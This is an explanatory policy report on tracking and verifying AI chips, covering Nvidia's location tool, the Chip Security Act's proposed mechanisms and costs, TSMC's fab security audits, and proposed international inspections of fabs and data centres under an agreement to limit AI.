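In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor how their chips perform across different data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The tool could also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers who install the tool to manage their own machines are also the least likely to be hiding them.

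Nvidia's public and private statements seem to differ. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored a bill on chip tracking, recalls that Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

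Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about Foster's account, so the only source for that account is Foster, who has an interest in the bill. The two statements could also both be true, because a company may be able to build a location check but doubt that it will withstand smugglers, or not want the law to require one.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster supports the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect illegal diversion. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

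The act has since become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from a lawmaker on 3 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) confirms that the text contains the act, and reports that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. The bill was not yet law at that point, but Bloomberg expected it to pass within days.

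Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from June, shows in detail how the act might work, though the negotiators may have changed some of it. The Secretary of Commerce could choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another reliable organisation, that it can account for every chip
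- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted landmark server

The requirements could differ by region and company, so the secretary could ask little of an American cloud company in Norway and much more of a new reseller in Southeast Asia.

The secretary could not use the amendment to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. The amendment would also exempt companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, from the security mechanisms, but the secretary could still ask them for information to maintain a record of exported chips, their locations and their users.

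This record is optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that it should be compulsory, to help enforce today's export rules and verify a future treaty. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the committee's version asks only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date can move goods in or out before the auditors arrive.

Rehman also complains about the timeline. The original bill gave the government 180 days to require the first mechanisms, while the later versions allow a year. If the act were signed in late December 2026, the secretary would have to report to Congress by July 2027, propose rules by September and require the mechanisms by December. An assessment of better mechanisms could take until the end of 2028, and the secretary would then have up to two more years to decide whether to require them. The department could act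 sooner than these deadlines.

Chips inside the United States would also be exempt. In cases like the one in Texas, where the buyers obtained the accelerators in America and then smuggled them out, nobody applies for an export licence, so nobody would add a location check at the border. The act would help in such cases only if Nvidia put the check into all of its accelerators, including those it sells in the United States. Nvidia might do so anyway to avoid maintaining two versions of the same software.

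### Cost, privacy and security

The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million over 2026–2031. Ten people could write rules and process licences, but they could hardly follow up 1,000 chips a month that fail to report as well, so most of that work would fall to the exporters.

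The estimate puts exporters' costs for answering the government's requests for information below $214 million a year, the threshold above which the law treats such a duty as a major burden. It excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because companies already need a licence to export these chips and the mechanisms would count as a condition of that licence. A software check would probably cost little per chip once it worked. Regular audits would cost more, since someone has to travel to each site.

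The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) argues in its findings that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Sputnik reports that three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made a similar case to congressional leaders and acknowledged that they would benefit from the law. Opponents, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, fear that it would reduce American companies' exports.

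A location check can be fairly unintrusive. Scher and Thiergart note that it may reveal only a chip's general location and does not require anyone to enter the data centre. The register is more intrusive because it would combine addresses, owners and quantities. A foreign government might not want American officials to have such a list of its data centres, and a thief would find it very useful. The June amendment requires the secretary to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing enhanced mechanisms.

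Any new function on a chip can contain a flaw. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued publicly against building kill switches and backdoors into chips, saying that hackers and hostile states could exploit them. This is a strong argument against a function that can turn off an accelerator remotely, but a weaker one against a location check that can only sign a random number. Even so, the location check's software needs access to the chip's key and an outside connection.

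Buyers may not trust this distinction. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later, Beijing objected to the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Customers in other countries could decide that a Chinese accelerator without a location check is safer to buy, even if it is slower. The June amendment provides for this by letting the secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

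## Testing the controls with audits and outside inspectors

A fab's managers can set sound rules for badges, counts and shipments without knowing whether staff follow them. Internal auditors, customers and certification evaluators each check compliance with some of these rules. Researchers have proposed sending international inspectors into fabs if governments agree to limit AI, but no such inspections take place today.

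### Internal audits and staged losses

ENISA expects a site to audit itself at planned intervals, focusing on important areas and those where earlier audits found problems. Auditors must not audit their own work. When they find a fault, the manager of that area has to correct it without undue delay. Somebody should then verify the correction, because otherwise the same fault tends to turn up again at the next audit.

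Auditors spend much of their time reading records, which doesn't help if the records are false, as when two employees sign for rejects they never counted. A staged loss is a better test. With the security manager's approval, a tester takes a marked reject out of a tray and waits to see whether the next count reveals the gap. Suppose a plant does this 20 times in a year and the staff notice every time. The true share of losses they would miss could still be as high as

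1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

because a team that misses 14% of losses has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. Even this rough limit is more than court cases can provide.

The tester needs supervision too, since a thief in that role could claim to be testing the count. Someone outside production should record each staged loss in advance and confirm that the piece comes back.

TSMC checks its computer systems with penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and red-team exercises, which imitate a whole attack. It also held 17 cybersecurity incident drills in 2025. It mentions no comparable test of its wafer counts.

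Most of the other published figures measure activity. TSMC has installed more than 800 AI devices that analyse camera images, and they produce over 80,000 warnings a month, or about 100 per device. In 2025 TSMC spent more than NT$1 billion on information security and used over 1,800 external security staff. These figures don't measure how many intrusions the cameras and guards missed.

Auditors also need to report to someone who has no stake in the results. TSMC's chief information security officer is also an operations executive, and chairs both committees that review security policy. An executive with both jobs can act quickly, but may have to choose between meeting a production target and following a security rule. As a safeguard, TSMC's security organisation reports every six months to a board committee led by an independent director.

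### Customers as auditors

Customers have a good reason to check a foundry's security, because they own the designs and most of the chips. For 2025, TSMC reported completing security questionnaires for 20 customers and passing eight customers' security reviews, close to the 21 and six in 2023. At most 28 of its 534 customers, or about 5%, therefore examined its security in these ways in 2025. They may account for a much larger share of production, since TSMC's two largest customers bring in 36% of its revenue, but the company does not name the customers that checked its security.

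A questionnaire is weaker than an audit because TSMC supplies the answers, while in an audit the customer can compare them with what happens on the factory floor. With either method, customers will mainly ask how the foundry protects their own designs and chips. They have little reason to look for production that the foundry hides from everyone.

A company can also pass an audit while a theft is under way. Customer audits in 2025 found no material deficiencies at TSMC, yet that same year the company discovered that its engineers had been passing 2-nanometre secrets to Chen Li-ming. The auditors could have missed this without being careless, because they were presumably looking at customers' data, while the thieves took TSMC's own process files. An auditor who visits for a few days is also unlikely to see an engineer showing a laptop to a friend.

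### What a certificate covers

Evaluators for a site certificate first check whether the policies in the site's security documentation suit the product, then visit to see whether staff follow them. They also have to judge every measure the site has changed or left out, which is probably the hardest part.

Suppose a site has no sensors on its fence and argues that a patrol passes every point every 20 minutes. An intruder who arrives at a random time would have an average of 10 minutes before the next patrol. If the wall behind the fence holds for only 5 minutes, the patrol will usually come too late, and the evaluator should reject the argument. The evaluator could accept the same argument from a site with a much stronger wall.

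Some companies also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security. TSMC has held one since 2008, with a full audit every three years and a shorter visit every year. ENISA considers such a certificate neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a Common Criteria evaluation. A company can have an excellent process for managing risks and still have weak physical security.

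A site certificate covers the protection of particular products and describes the site at the time of the evaluation. The site can change before the certificate expires. In March 2025, Germany's BSI certified TSMC's Fab 12, where Chen Li-ming had once worked. He is known to have photographed the same file about the 2-nanometre process twice, once before the certification and once after. The photographs do not discredit the certificate, which concerns security chips, but customers should not treat it as a guarantee against insiders.

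A larger gap is that the evaluation assumes that management is honest. ENISA makes top management responsible for protecting the product, and the security manager reports to top management. Management also approves the documents and can prepare staff for the visit. Evaluators may well notice if employees do not know a rule, but they would struggle to notice that senior managers had agreed to hide a production run. The certificate is meant to reassure customers worried about insider theft, not to show governments that the company itself is honest.

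### When the owner may be the one diverting

An international agreement to limit AI would create this second worry. Governments might agree to cap the number of AI chips or to let fabs make only approved designs, and each would want to know whether the others were complying. The fab's owner or its host state would then be the most likely to cheat.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating many times more expensive, though they also see some use in combining weaker measures. Most of a fab's ordinary controls would do little to stop such a state, because the people who operate them take orders from it.

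| Control | Against a dishonest employee | Against the owner or host state | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | The thief has to recruit a colleague | Managers choose both people | An inspector as one of the two |
| Cameras | Guards can review the pictures | The owner can move, stop or edit them | Their own cameras, which sign each picture |
| Production records | The thief has to falsify several | The owner controls all of them | Records from suppliers in other countries |
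| Piece count | Colleagues may notice a gap | The owner can keep hidden output off the list | Their own count, at a time they choose |
| Exit checks | Guards can stop the thief | Guards let the truck through | A permanent watch on every exit |

The earlier calculation about finding accomplices doesn't apply here either, because a state can order people to cooperate and threaten those who refuse.

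### Hidden output and undeclared machines

Baker distinguishes between moving AI chips to undeclared locations, hosting them there, and tampering with chips at known locations. Fab inspectors would mostly focus on the first. A state could obtain chips for a secret site by underreporting its fabs' output or by using machines it never declared.

Even a small amount of under-reporting would matter. Suppose a large fab makes 100,000 wafers a month and the state wants 100,000 secret accelerators. At 15 working accelerators per wafer, as in the earlier example, it needs

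100,000 / 15 ≈ 6,700 wafers

This is less than 7% of one month's output, and an owner could disguise it as breakage or poor yield. Inspectors can look for the difference in the records of foreign companies that sell blank wafers and memory, which are much stronger evidence than records from anyone the owner can instruct. The secret accelerators would also need 800,000 memory stacks, not counting those lost in packages that fail, and only three companies make such memory.

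To find undeclared machines, inspectors could compare a fab's actual layout with the design the state has declared, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities. In an advanced fab, they should first count the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. If ASML has delivered 20 to a country and inspectors find 19 in the declared fabs, they need to ask where the other one is.

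The number of machines also limits how much a fab can produce. Suppose each EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time, and has to expose every wafer 20 times to print its different layers. One machine can then support

150 × 24 × 0.8 / 20 = 144 wafers a day

In a hypothetical fab, ten machines could support about 43,000 wafers a month. If the fab declares 35,000, inspectors should ask it to account for the remaining machine time. Repairs, test wafers and repeated exposures might well explain the difference. In a real inspection, they would need actual figures for each machine and chip.

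Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, which were weak at finding entire undeclared sites. Governments then greatly strengthened the inspection system. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems adopted since, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so this record is encouraging but inconclusive. Secret fabs should be easier to rule out, at least for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because such fabs are too large and complex. They expect this to become less certain if fewer or simpler chips are enough for dangerous AI.

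### Watching the factory gate

Baker's list of nuclear methods includes "perimeter portal continuous monitoring", which means keeping inspectors or instruments permanently at a factory's fence and exits. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned certain missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to an American one in Utah. They could check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and did not need to watch every step of production inside.

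The same approach would be practical for wafers. A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month ships about 133 boxes of 25 wafers a day. If an inspector needs five minutes to count the wafers in each box and seal it, the work takes

133 × 5 minutes ≈ 11 hours a day

Two inspectors on different shifts could manage this, although a round-the-clock watch on several exits would require more people.

But a missile is much harder to hide than a die. The inspectors in Votkinsk could ignore anyone on foot, while a fab sends thousands of people home every day, any of whom could have a die in a pocket. Fabs also send out scrap, machine parts and empty containers. A gate watch would therefore be poor at preventing small thefts. It would be better at detecting the large diversion a state is likely to attempt, because 6,700 wafers fill almost 270 boxes. The wafers could still leave in small batches among other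 goods, so inspectors would also have to examine those loads.

### What the newer proposals add

Scher and Thiergart propose inspections inside fabs. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees to check that a fab has the capacity it claims, that it puts any required security features on its chips, and that it doesn't make or distribute chips without permission. Companies would also keep a chain of custody so that inspectors could follow new chips after they left the fab.

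*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also considers stopping production altogether. Verifying that a fab has closed is easier than verifying that it makes only permitted chips, because satellite pictures and electricity use reveal a good deal about whether it is running. Closure would also sacrifice far more, since the world would lose the permitted chips along with the prohibited ones.

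*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with similar measures for data centres. Inspectors would be on site, along with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. If these measures could not show that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

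Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors to monitor chip use and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Without inspections, tracking would rely largely on what the fabs report, so a false first entry would be hard to find.

### Checking a random sample

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, so they would choose some at random from a list and ask to see them. Suppose that 1% of the items on the list are missing. The chance that a check of 300 items finds at least one gap is

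1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 0.1% are missing, the same check is much less likely to succeed:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

To get back to a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, the inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips. At two minutes per chip, that would take 100 hours instead of 10. They could also draw a new sample of 300 each quarter, which would give them about a 70% chance of finding a missing chip within a year if the same chips stay missing.

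On a list of one million accelerators, a tenth of a percent is 1,000 chips, worth about $32 million at the lower price estimated earlier. Sampling is therefore good at limiting how much a state can divert, but it can't reliably show that nothing was diverted.

Inspectors should choose the items themselves and announce them only on arrival, so the owner has no time to borrow chips from another site. They should also read each chip's identity, because an owner could otherwise show them the same 300 chips in two buildings.

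However large the sample, this check finds only listed items that are missing from the building, so it cannot find chips that the owner never listed. Inspectors can partly cover this gap by picking chips in the building and looking for them in the records. To find chips that have already gone to a secret site, they need the gate watch and the suppliers' records.

### Could inspectors leak secrets or slow production?

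An inspector with a badge is also an insider, and might come from a country with its own chip industry. An inspector who walks through a fab every month could learn which machines it uses and how it arranges them. An inspector could also misuse a count of finished wafers, which reveals how much each customer has ordered.

The usual answer is managed access, which international rules on chemical weapons inspections already allow. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens and choose the route, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. At a fab, they would need to count wafer carriers but not read process recipes. The host could cover whatever it wants to hide, so the agreement should give inspectors another way to check any covered area, such as watching what enters and leaves it.

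Baker answers the secrecy objection by pointing out that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. This is a fair reply for data centres, whose locations may be sensitive but are hard to keep secret. It is less convincing for fabs, because their most valuable secrets are inside the building and a competitor could use them.

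Instruments can replace some of the people. A camera in a sealed case can sign each picture with a secret key, so that any later change is detectable, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened the case. But the host may fear that the camera contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors fear that the host has altered it. One solution is for the host to build ten cameras and the inspectors to take apart five chosen at random. If the host has tampered with two of the ten, the chance that the inspectors pick neither is 56/252, or about 22%. The host can examine the other five before installing them.

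Delays are a serious concern because a fab runs day and night and cannot easily make up lost hours. At 100,000 wafers a month and $17,000 per wafer, stopping the whole fab for an hour would hold up

137 × $17,000 ≈ $2.3 million

of production. Dust from a careless visitor could also ruin wafers. Both problems are good reasons to do most of the checking at the gate, in the wafer store and through cameras, and to enter the cleanroom only when something needs explaining.

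Baker estimates that if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres, direct inspections would cost about as much as states have accepted for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, or less. Inspecting fabs would add to this, but there are few of them, and the cost would be small compared with the value of the chips they make.

### People who report

A large secret needs many people to keep it. Suppose 50 employees know that their fab under-reports its output, and each has a 2% chance of telling an inspector within a year. The chance that at least one does so is

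1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If fear reduces each person's chance of reporting to 0.2%, the chance that at least one person reports falls to about 10%. It also falls to about 10% if only five people know, so reporting is most useful against schemes that involve many employees. These figures assume that people decide independently, but an arrest could frighten all of them at once.

Employees who tell a foreign inspector about secret production could lose their jobs. In some countries they could also be prosecuted, because such reports may break laws on trade secrets or national security. An agreement would have to require each state to exempt these reports from those laws. Employees would still depend on a promise from the government they are reporting, so some would also need a safe way to leave the country with their families.

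Inspectors can protect employees by interviewing many of them, chosen at random, in private and for the same length of time, so that the employer cannot tell who said something useful. If inspectors speak only to employees who ask for a meeting, everyone can see who those employees are.

Companies have reporting channels too, but these suit ordinary complaints better than accusations against the company itself. TSMC has a channel for its suppliers' employees and keeps the identities of those who use it confidential. It received nine reports there in 2025, about matters such as wages, working conditions and unequal treatment, and it mentions no stolen chips or secrets in its summary. Suppliers' employees may have seen nothing suspicious, or they may not have thought of a grievance channel as the place to report theft.

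A 2019 European Union directive bans retaliation against people who report certain breaches of EU law and requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide a confidential reporting channel. An AI agreement could build on such laws, but it would also need a channel that neither the company nor the host government can read.

### Why some researchers think a year is enough

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of fab inspections as "High" and expect that governments could design and introduce them in less than a year. They reason that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, that cameras and inventory audits already exist, and that inspections don't depend on developing a new chip. Location checks that need more secure chips would take longer, since new chips take years to replace existing ones.

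The estimate assumes that governments everywhere want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

Barnett and colleagues rate the surveillance and inspection of fabs only as "Medium", although Scher worked on both papers. The two ratings can both be right, because the first means that no major technical obstacle stands in the way, while "Medium" means that putting the measure into practice would take significant effort. Inspectors know how to count boxes, but someone still has to negotiate which rooms they may enter, train them to work in a cleanroom and agree on what happens when a count is wrong.

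Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, but warns that states could refuse to admit inspectors, and that states expecting an agreement might stockpile chips before it takes effect. Inspectors who later counted every new wafer at the fabs correctly could still miss that stockpile.
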